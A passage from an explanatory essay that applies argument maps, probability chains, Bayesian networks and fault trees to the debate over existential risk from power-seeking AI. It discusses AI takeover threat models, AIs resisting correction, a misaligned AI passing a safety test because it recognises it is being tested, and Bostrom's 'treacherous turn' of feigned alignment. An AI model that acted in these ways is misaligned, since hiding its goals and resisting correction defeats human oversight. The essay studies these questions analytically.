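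Support arrows can also show disagreements among people who support the same conclusion. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) turns documents about disaster policy into graphs that an expert can edit and recalculate. In one example, four arguments support creating an outreach strategy, two because it would let the public take part in decisions and two because it would help officials manage the public. The second pair also attacks the first. Similarly, people in the AI dispute who agree about A often disagree about why B is false.

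To represent how good an argument is, a quantitative framework gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1, and attackers reduce it. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out a rule called DF-QuAD, which becomes quite simple when there are only attacks:

final strength of X = base strength of X × (1 − final strength of attacker 1) × (1 − final strength of attacker 2) × …

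Leave E and G out for the moment, so that there are no loops, and give A, B, C and D base strengths of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. These numbers are only for illustration. Without F, D keeps its 0.5, C falls to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, B to 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, and A to 0.8 × 0.61 = 0.49. Adding F changes these results by an amount that depends on how strong F is:

| Argument | Without F | F has strength 0.1 | F has strength 0.9 |
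|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A careless remark now has little effect compared with a strong argument. A computer can handle a loop, such as the one between D and E, by adjusting all the strengths together until they stop changing.

However, these strengths aren't probabilities, and it isn't obvious what anyone should believe or do on the basis of a strength of 0.64. The rule also doesn't supply the base strengths. Han and colleagues tested methods that get them from language models, using questions such as which side won a debate. An existing method, which has a model generate arguments for and against and then combines their strengths, was right about 66 percent of the time. A language model asked directly was right 74 percent of the time. Their own method, which builds the arguments from the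 positions of each debate's participants, was right 78 percent of the time. Both argument-based methods used the same kind of rule for combining strengths, so much of the difference between them probably came from how they built the graph and chose the base strengths.

Another approach gives each attack a weight. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes frameworks in which a person may ignore attacks up to a fixed budget. Suppose E's attack on D has weight 1 and D's attack on E has weight 3. With a budget of 1, a person may ignore E's attack but not D's, and {B, D} then becomes a grounded extension of the five-argument map. A supporter of A would need a budget of 3 to make {A, C, E} a grounded extension. If the two sides can agree on the weights, the budget measures how much awkward evidence each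 has to overlook.

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed that the success of an attack should sometimes depend on the audience. In a value-based framework, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Such a framework can represent the objection of people who would welcome an AI takeover. Suppose H attacks A on the grounds that AIs would be worthy successors to humanity, so a takeover would be no catastrophe. H promotes the flourishing of intelligence in any form, and A promotes human survival. If an audience ranks human survival higher, H's attack fails, and whether A stands depends on the rest of the map. If it ranks them the other way, H defeats A, whatever happens between D and E. More evidence about training would not resolve the disagreement over values between these audiences.

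Values don't help us assess D and E, which are claims about how training works. Caring more about technological progress than about safety gives someone no additional reason to think that AIs lack a drive to resist correction. A framework that let this preference block E's attack would treat wishful thinking as a reason.

### Looking inside the arguments

All these repairs still leave out an argument's internal structure. In structured argumentation, the mapmaker writes down premises and rules of inference, which determine the arguments and the arrows between them. One version is assumption-based argumentation, which Baldi and colleagues build on. The mapmaker lists rules, assumptions that people may challenge, and a contrary for each assumption. An argument uses the rules to deduce a conclusion from assumptions. If it proves the contrary of an assumption, it attacks every argument that uses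 that assumption.

Suppose C uses the assumption that drives emerge from training, together with a rule that capable systems with such drives will resist correction. E is then just C's assumption on its own, which the map of points did not show. Now suppose somebody refutes E with an argument that has no attackers. On the map of points, F has already defeated D, C's only attacker, so C and A both survive. We would be accepting that AIs will resist correction after rejecting the only reason given for thinking so. In the assumption-based version, refuting E also defeats C, because C needs that assumption, so B survives and we reject A.

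ASPIC+, another structured system, distinguishes strict rules, which have no exceptions, from defeasible rules, which normally hold but can have exceptions. It allows the three kinds of objection from the umbrella example, and an objection undercuts an argument by challenging its use of a defeasible rule. Thorstad's objection would undercut the argument for AI risk, because it challenges the step from "power would help an AI" to "the AI will seize power". ASPIC+ can also rank arguments, so that a weak one fails to defeat a strong one.

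Structured systems also handle missing arguments better. In an incomplete framework, the mapmaker marks some arguments as uncertain and works out the result for every combination that might be present. If F and G are uncertain in the AI example, A is undecided when neither is present, accepted when only F is present, and rejected whenever G is present. This only works for arguments that somebody has already thought of.

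Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, trace this kind of uncertainty to the premises and rules. Two arguments that need the same doubtful premise will be present or absent together, as C and E would be. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that ASPIC+ with uncertain premises and rules can represent patterns of this kind that a framework with independently uncertain arguments cannot.

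To get all this detail, somebody has to write the rules. Carlsmith, Erhardt and the others already found it difficult to state the premises, and a structured framework needs premises for the objections and replies as well.

### Can a computer work out the answer?

A computer can find the grounded extension quickly, in time roughly proportional to the number of arguments and arrows. Preferred extensions are much harder to compute. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method always finds one quickly. Deciding whether an argument belongs to all of them is harder still (Π₂ᵖ-complete). Even confirming that a set is a preferred extension requires ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it.

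There can also be very many preferred extensions. Twenty unconnected standoffs like the one between D and E would produce 2²⁰, or slightly more than a million. A person would have more trouble reading them all than a computer would have finding one. These are worst cases, though, and an ordinary computer should be able to handle a map of a few hundred arguments, mostly in chains.

### Do people judge arguments this way?

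Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested the idea that an argument recovers when something defeats its attacker. They showed 20 people in Dubai short arguments, such as one concluding that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. They then presented an attack (the battery is new today, so it works), followed by a defence (the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery). Average confidence in the original conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.9 at first, 4.0 after the attack and 5.2 after the defence. Under Dung's rules, the original argument should be as acceptable after the defence as it was before the attack.

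In a second experiment, with 47 people, some participants saw two defences that contradicted each other. For instance, the attack on the original argument assumed that Cody is a bird, and the defences were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. The grounded extension is empty in this case, but both preferred extensions include the original argument, because Cody isn't a bird in either. Confidence recovered about as well as it did with a single defence, which fits the preferred extensions better than the grounded one.

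Defenders of the catastrophe case are often in Cody's position. One defender might say that people won't be able to correct AI because it will improve too fast, and another that it will improve slowly and people will come to depend on it too much to turn it off. They can't both be right about the speed, but both attack B. People who reason like Rahwan's participants would count B as answered, although B would still stand if AI improved slowly and people stayed independent of it.

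Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the test with 390 volunteers across three experiments. In the closest replication, confidence was 5.61 at first and 5.21 after the defence, so the recovery was again incomplete. Showing all the arguments at once made no significant difference. People may lower their confidence in any argument that has attracted an objection. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out another possibility, that participants had a different graph in mind. If the battery works, that is some evidence that somebody changed it, so the attacks might go in both directions.

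The same doubt arises about the AI map. B could also attack C, since engineers might correct a tendency to resist correction. Adding an arrow from B to C shrinks the grounded extension from {A, C, E, F} to {E, F} and leaves A undecided. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether that arrow belongs on the map, and it affects the result as much as a new argument would.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues also question whether experiments can show how people should argue. People are bad at reasoning about probability, and nobody gives up probability theory because of it. That seems right, but a map meant to help people who disagree has to produce verdicts that make sense to them.

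The many rival rules for choosing extensions give the same results on simple chains, so Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, used 12 more complex graphs with 60 arguments in all. Their 61 students imagined hunting for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. Greg might say that Hans is untrustworthy, while Hans says the same of Irina. The students saw both the text and the graph. They judged each argument, discussed it in small groups and then judged it again.

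The grounded extension correctly predicted 75.0 percent of the final judgments, and the preferred extensions predicted 68.4 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. A rule called CF2 did about as well as the grounded extension, at 75.5 percent. CF2 divides the graph into clusters of arguments that attack one another in loops. It follows the arrows from cluster to cluster, choosing as many compatible arguments as it can in each and removing whatever they attack in later clusters.

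The grounded extension succeeded partly because the study's design led it to leave 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever there was any doubt would have matched it very well, and 22 students seem to have done roughly that. Another 27 were consistent but more willing to accept or reject arguments, and CF2 predicted their judgments best, getting 79.8 percent right. According to *SCF2* (2019), which proposes a refinement of CF2, most of these 27 agreed with CF2 on 11 of the 12 graphs. So the students did not all use one rule, even though they could see the whole graph and had no stake in where the treasure was.

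For *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) chose flu vaccines, a subject on which people already had opinions. They collected 80 responses from 69 people, who read one or both of two dialogues. In one, a speaker says hospital staff don't need the vaccine because the virus spreads only through the air and a mask is enough, and the other speaker replies that it also spreads by touch. At each of five stages, participants rated their agreement with every statement and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another.

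Many participants saw a different graph from the one Polberg and Hunter intended. They saw support where the graph had only attacks, and they added direct attacks between statements that were connected only through other statements. A reader of the AI map might similarly see F as a direct reason to believe A, although four arrows separate them. Participants also relied on their own knowledge, which they didn't always disclose, and correct information that was new to them didn't necessarily change their minds.

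## What happens when each premise is given a probability?

A list of premises can't show that someone finds one of them likely and another doubtful. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability:

1. APS systems feasible by 2070: 65 percent.
2. Strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. Alignment much harder: 40 percent.
4. High-impact power-seeking: 65 percent.
5. Disempowerment of humanity: 40 percent.
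6. Existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

This works only because each number assumes that the earlier premises are true. The chance that it rains and you get wet is the chance of rain multiplied by the chance that you get wet *if* it rains. Using your chance of getting wet on an average day would give too low an answer, because most days are dry. Similarly, the 65 percent for premise 4 is the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage in a world where people can build APS systems, want to, and find aligned ones much harder to make. Carlsmith thinks the probability is a lot higher in that world than it is overall, because developers would probably be building misaligned systems that some of them were tempted to deploy. The chance that the first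 four premises are all true is only 13.5 percent.

Halving any of the six probabilities halves the result, but making a premise certain raises the result more if that premise started with a lower probability. Making premise 6 certain would raise the result from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, while making premise 3 or premise 5 certain would raise it to 12.8 percent. The result cannot exceed the smallest of the six probabilities.

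When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but his note doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones had changed.

### What the reviewers thought

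Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review the argument, and twelve of them made their probabilities public. In 2023, 21 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) did the same. The table gives their median answers. It leaves out two reviewers: Nate Soares, who merged some premises, and an anonymous computer scientist, who mostly gave upper or lower limits.

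| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 80% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 10% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 40% |

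The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent (Thorstad) to more than 77 percent (Soares). The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent. They rated the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. Premise 6 is partly a question about values, so forecasting skill may not help much in judging it.

People can also agree on the total for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at about 2 percent, but Wallace gave premise 1 a probability of 10 percent and premise 4 a probability of 95 percent, while the engineer gave them 90 and 10 percent. Their totals don't show how differently they would respond to learning that premise 1 was true. If they changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17 percent and the engineer's to only 2.5 percent.

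By late 2026, AI systems work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved famous conjectures that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. People can still argue about whether any current system has all three APS properties, but 65 percent by 2070 now looks far too low for premise 1. If premise 1 were 100 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, Carlsmith's overall probability would be 7.9 percent.

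But the other numbers should probably change too. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40 percent partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers won't have that long.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate, and put his chances at about 2 percent. That is close to the chance of six heads in a row. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. It has three parts:

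- People don't condition properly on the earlier stages.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

On the first point, Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the campaign he already expected and had not asked what he would believe after watching Trump win the earlier stages (quoted in the programmer Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, 2016). A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought and should get much better odds for the fifth.

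Knowing about overconfidence can make the third problem worse. According to a reference entry, *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. That might mean an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Without a market as evidence, 90 percent would have sounded reckless to anyone who had read that people who claim to be 90 percent sure are wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

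In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against reasoning this way at all, which seems too strong. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if the product is wrong, at least one of the probabilities is wrong. If the problem is poor conditioning, an estimator can improve it by imagining in some detail, before giving premise 4 a number, how premises 1 to 3 came to be true and what else would then be true of the world. It also helps to estimate the probability of the outcome directly and see whether the two answers agree.

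Carlsmith anticipated these problems and, as one check, shortened the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. But Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version and had tried to make the answers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence. Carlsmith also points out that very few premises can hide how many things have to happen. To allow for power-seeking catastrophes in which some of the six premises are false, Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two.

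Some people's overall estimates were higher than the product of their premise probabilities. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall figure. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce gaps like these, but they don't prove it occurred, because a group's medians don't have to multiply to its median overall estimate, and Kokotajlo may have been counting routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover. For most of the other reviewers, the two figures were about the same, perhaps because they had calculated their overall estimates by multiplying.

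### A five-stage estimate in dispute

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made an estimate of this kind in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives humanity five ways to avoid catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

- Nobody ever builds AIs that could seize power (10 percent).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70 percent).
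- Better alignment methods work (70 percent).
- People catch the AIs doing something alarming and shut them down (60 percent).
- The AIs are unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog finds even that much risk appalling.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in 2026 that the estimate has all three faults on Yudkowsky's list. Bentham's Bulldog had known about the fallacy and denied committing it. He argued that if Trump passed three stages he would very likely pass the rest, whereas an AI that comes out of ordinary training misaligned might still be fixed or caught. Harms answered that people can tell themselves they are conditioning each probability on the earlier stages and still not do it well enough.

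If ordinary training fails, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is a reason to be less hopeful about better methods too. If those also fail, the AIs may be good at hiding their goals, and so harder to catch. Lowering both the 70 percent chance that better methods work and the 60 percent chance of a shutdown to 40 percent would triple the risk, to 7.8 percent. These replacement numbers are illustrative, but neither change is drastic.

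Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. One power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually lose control because they have to compete with AIs. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse by humans, but gave it a separate estimate of 8 percent.

Much of the dispute, however, is about whether current models are aligned rather than about method. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that they more or less are, and that the danger is that future ones will go wrong. Harms thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much damage. Someone who agrees with Harms would reject the 70 percent for ordinary training, even if Bentham's Bulldog had conditioned the other probabilities carefully.

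### Does doom need many things to go right, or does survival?

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's argument as its example of a conjunctive model, in which a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. The disaster can therefore be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

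In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares reverses the structure of Carlsmith's argument, saying that survival requires many things to go right and that failing at any of them leads to catastrophe. He agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but thinks that number is much too low. The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly objects in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's premises focus readers on avoiding a catastrophe, when the task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks this biases readers towards low estimates.

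Someone whose probabilities were perfectly consistent would get the same answer whether the premises described steps to doom or steps to survival. Carlsmith also wrote the six premises in positive form, as six ways for things to turn out fine, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. But suppose you are unsure about everything and give every premise 60 percent, out of a vague feeling that it is more likely than not. If doom takes six steps, its probability is 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent. If survival takes six steps, the probability of survival is about 5 percent and the probability of doom is about 95 percent.

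Harms has a parody in which splitting survival into many steps makes extinction look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. A 99 percent chance of survival sounds generous for a year like 2093, about which nobody knows anything. But applying 99 percent to every year implies a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

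Critics can therefore accuse defenders of the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Anyone who lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each and adds them up will make the outcome look very likely. Ten routes at 10 percent each add up to certainty. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is only 65 percent, and it falls to 40 percent if the true probability of each is 5 percent. People seldom add the numbers explicitly. More often, they say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the reader to imagine a high probability.

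Experimental evidence suggests that the way someone draws up such a list affects the probabilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for specific causes, such as the battery, and a last one for "all other problems". People who saw the whole diagram assigned 7.8 percent of failures to the last branch. Others saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39 percent. They should therefore have assigned about 47 percent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for what was missing. When the experimenters split one branch into two, people gave the pair a larger share than they had given the single branch.

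These people were dividing up the causes of a familiar breakdown, which is easier than forecasting an unprecedented event. If even mechanics overlook that the ignition system is missing from a diagram, the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would have added for other routes could easily be too little. Whoever draws the diagram can also influence the total by choosing which branches to split. A defender will probably get a higher total by dividing "AI takeover" into five routes, while a critic will probably get a lower one by dividing "people fix the problem" instead.

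### Uncertain numbers

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist who posts as Froolow surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed AGI would be invented. Froolow averaged the answers for each premise as odds, converted the averages back to probabilities, and multiplied them to get an 18.7 percent risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI. When Froolow asked for the risk directly, the average was 23.2 percent.

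Averages hide how much people disagree, which is a form of parameter uncertainty (doubt about the numbers in a model). Froolow's program picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had earlier used the same method to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe.

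The results bunch at the low end because low and high answers don't cancel out in a product. Four answers of 60 percent multiply to 13 percent. A fifth answer of 10 percent cuts that to 1.3 percent, and even a sixth answer of 100 percent can't raise it.

Froolow's headline figure of 1.6 percent was the geometric mean of the odds across 5,000 results. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of results, and converts that back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.65 percent, about six times as high.

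Several readers objected that the geometric mean is the wrong choice here. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 1 percent and an even chance that it is 50 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent. The same problem appears in Froolow's own results. If there is a 5 percent chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50 percent, that alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points, so the total can't be 1.6 percent. The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining several forecasters' opinions about one event. Froolow preferred it only weakly, and cared more about the spread of results than about any average.

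Another objection is that the simulation treats a person's answers as unrelated. If one respondent gives every premise 95 percent and another gives every premise 15 percent, their overall probabilities are 74 percent and almost zero, which average 37 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.8 percent, because most mixtures include several low numbers. In the real survey, multiplying each person's own answers gave an ordinary average of about 17 percent, compared with 9.65 percent for the mixtures. Froolow thought the correlations were too small to change the general picture, but they matter to anyone who wants a single number.

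The simulation does support the more modest conclusion that a funder who plans for a risk of about 10 percent may be preparing for a world that few of the simulations produced. Many gave almost no risk, and a few gave a great deal. Froolow suggests spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, especially whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

### Uncertain structure

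More accurate probabilities won't help if the model's structure is wrong. In a later essay, Froolow kept the survey's average probabilities for the premises and changed only the structure. Carlsmith's chain doesn't include time, so it covers whether an AI gets through every stage but not whether something else happens first. Froolow's version models which happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic.

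Survey respondents' median dates were around 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe, if one happened, and 2060 for a solution to alignment, which would be slightly too late. But about a fifth of them expected the solution to come first. When Froolow drew dates at random from the survey thousands of times, the solution sometimes came first, and the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. Assuming that AGI is invented in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the estimated risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

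Some of that reduction isn't good news, because in some runs another disaster happened first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which Froolow admits is probably unrealistic. Froolow claims only that a change few people had thought to discuss lowered the estimate by about a third, not that the new model is better in every way.

Other changes to the structure would raise the estimated risk. Froolow's first essay mentions that the chain seems to assume only one AGI, but containing one may do nothing to contain the next. If each of ten generations of AI independently carried a 5 percent risk, the total risk would be about 40 percent. The generations wouldn't be independent, because people would learn from the early ones and the same mistake could affect all ten, but a chain of six probabilities can't represent either effect.

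## Can a Bayesian network hold the evidence and the links between premises?

Carlsmith's chain has one number per premise and cannot show that several premises depend on the same fact, but a Bayesian network can. Its nodes are uncertain claims, connected by arrows that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from one claim to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each claim with parents has a table of its probability for every combination of their states, and a claim without parents has a single probability.

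To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, in which every claim is either true or false, look up one number in each table and multiply them:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". In Carlsmith's chain each probability depends on all the earlier premises, but in a Bayesian network a claim's probability depends only on its parents, so leaving out an arrow is an assumption. If the only arrow into "you get wet" comes from "it rains", once you know whether it rained, learning the forecast doesn't change the probability that you got wet. That would be wrong if the forecast had made you take an umbrella, and the network would need another arrow.

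### Three premises that share a cause

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has three premises: ordinary training won't align AI, better methods won't either, and people won't catch the misaligned systems in time. If each has a probability of 0.5 and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.5³, or 0.125.

All three are more likely, though, if alignment is a hard problem. So add a fourth claim, "alignment is hard", with a probability of 0.5 and an arrow to each premise. Each premise has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.1 if it isn't. (All these numbers are for illustration.) Taken singly, the premises look the same as before, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 is still 0.5. But the probability that all three are true is now

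0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

which is almost three times as high. Someone using a chain could get the same answer, but only by giving 50 percent to the first premise, 82 percent to the second given the first, and 89 percent to the third given both. Few people would think of giving 89 percent to a premise that looked like a coin toss when they considered it alone. This is roughly the mistake of which Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog.

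Now suppose researchers train a model with the best method they have, and it still pursues a goal that nobody intended. Say this result had a probability of 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.2 if it isn't. Before the experiment, the probability of a bad result was 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with alignment being hard and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with it not being hard. The bad result leaves only these two possibilities, so the probability that alignment is hard is now 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The probability of each premise rises to 0.7, and the probability of all three rises to 0.547. If the experiment had gone well, the probability of all three would have fallen to 0.244.

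The experiment changes the probability of the premise about whether people will catch misaligned systems, even though that wasn't its subject. With a plain list, somebody would have to remember to make the change.

Two arrows into the same claim have a different effect. Suppose an aligned AI always passes a certain safety test, while a misaligned one passes only if it recognises that it is being tested. Before the test, there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is aligned and, independently, a 20 percent chance that it will recognise the test. The total chance of a pass is 60 percent, so a pass raises the chance that the AI is aligned to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83 percent. If we then learn that it recognised the test, the chance falls back to 50 percent, because it would have passed either way. An attack graph could also use an arrow to show that recognition undercuts the argument from the test result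 to alignment, but the network also gives the size of the effect and can account for a mere suspicion that the AI recognised the test.

### What the extra detail costs

A claim with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. Three parents require 8, and ten require 1,024. Full tables for Carlsmith's six premises would contain 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needed only six because the chain uses one entry from each table, the one for the case where every earlier premise is true. The other 57 matter for other questions, such as how likely a trillion dollars of damage is if alignment is easy but a careless company skips it.

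Modellers can supply fewer numbers by using a "noisy or" table, in which each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect. Ten causes then need only ten numbers. The table assumes that the causes don't strengthen or weaken one another, but in the AI case they might well do so.

The ban on loops is awkward because AI development has many feedback loops. For example, more capable AI attracts investment, which pays for more capable AI. A modeller can break this loop by using separate points for each year, so that capability in 2027 affects investment in 2027, which affects capability in 2028. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that modelling such dynamics greatly increases the number of parameters to estimate.

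The arrows in an argument map and a Bayesian network can also point in opposite directions. An argument map has an arrow from smoke to fire because smoke is a reason to believe that there is a fire, while a Bayesian network usually has an arrow from fire to smoke because the fire causes the smoke. Confusing the two directions can change the answer. Suppose someone treats the three premises above as reasons to think that alignment is hard, and draws the arrows from the premises to that claim. The premises now have no common parent and no arrows between them, so they are independent in the calculation, and the probability that all three are true drops back to 0.125.

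### From an argument map to a network and back

An argument map of a criminal trial can be converted into a Bayesian network. In a Wigmore chart, one arrow might run from a witness's testimony to the claim that the accused was at the scene, and another from that claim to guilt. The modeller reverses both arrows, because guilt makes it likelier that the accused was there, and being there makes it likelier that the witness says so. The witness's bad eyesight, which was an objection on the chart, becomes a second parent of the testimony. Next, the modeller looks for common causes that the chart left out. If two witnesses talked to each other before the trial, their testimonies need a connection, or the calculation will count one memory twice. Finally, the modeller fills in the probability tables with numbers that the chart doesn't contain.

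One can recover the reasons from the network by entering all the evidence, noting the probability of guilt, and then withdrawing one item at a time. If the probability falls, that item was a reason to believe in guilt, and if it rises, the item was a reason against. The bad eyesight is a reason against guilt when the testimony is also entered but makes no difference on its own, which identifies it as an undercutter.

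In the small attack graph of the AI dispute, arguments D (people design AI, so it has no drive to resist correction) and E (such drives emerge from training) attacked each other, which made a loop. A Bayesian network replaces them with a single claim, "training produces a drive to resist correction", which is either true or false. The argument that gradient descent, rather than the designers, sets the parameters makes this claim more probable but not certain. A new objection shifts the probability of catastrophe by some amount, whereas in the attack graph it could reverse the verdict.

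Engineers have tried to make it routine to convert a safety argument into a Bayesian network. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a report for NASA, describes a method by Zhao and colleagues in which an analyst first rewrites the argument as a series of Toulmin's claims, data and warrants. The analyst then replaces each one with a ready-made piece of network, supplies the probabilities and uses a program to calculate the confidence in the conclusion. In another method, by Denney, Pai and Habli, the network roughly copies the shape of the argument, and confidence in a claim is the weighted average of confidence in its supports. For example, confidence that a computation is correct is an average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. An average seems wrong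 here, because a perfect proof that software meets the wrong specification would produce a middling score even though the computation would be wrong.

### Bostrom and Goertzel on a fault tree

Engineers use a simpler relative of the Bayesian network, the fault tree, to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The disaster is at the top, with its possible causes below. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it do, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

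Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can take over the world. An AND gate joins six conditions:

1. Such a superintelligence is possible.
2. People build a "seed" AI that starts the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
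6. Nobody deters it from acting on them.

They added points for decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research, with arrows to the conditions that each decision would affect. (A Bayesian network with decisions in it is an influence diagram.)

Barrett and Baum were unsure which gate to use in one part of their tree. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in beforehand, including making the AI's goals safe and keeping them stable as the AI changes. Perhaps any one would be enough, or perhaps developers need all four, so the gate is marked "AND/OR?", and they suggest giving each version a probability. The choice of gate can matter more than the precision of the other estimates. Suppose each measure has a 30 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. If one success is enough, the chance of overall failure is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. If all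 four have to succeed, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

The 2016 tree has no probabilities. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, supplied some in order to compare Bostrom with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had published long criticisms of Bostrom's arguments. They found three disagreements that matched conditions 3 to 5:

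- Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel thinks that lies quickly become too complicated for an AI less intelligent than people, so it would give itself away first. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble".
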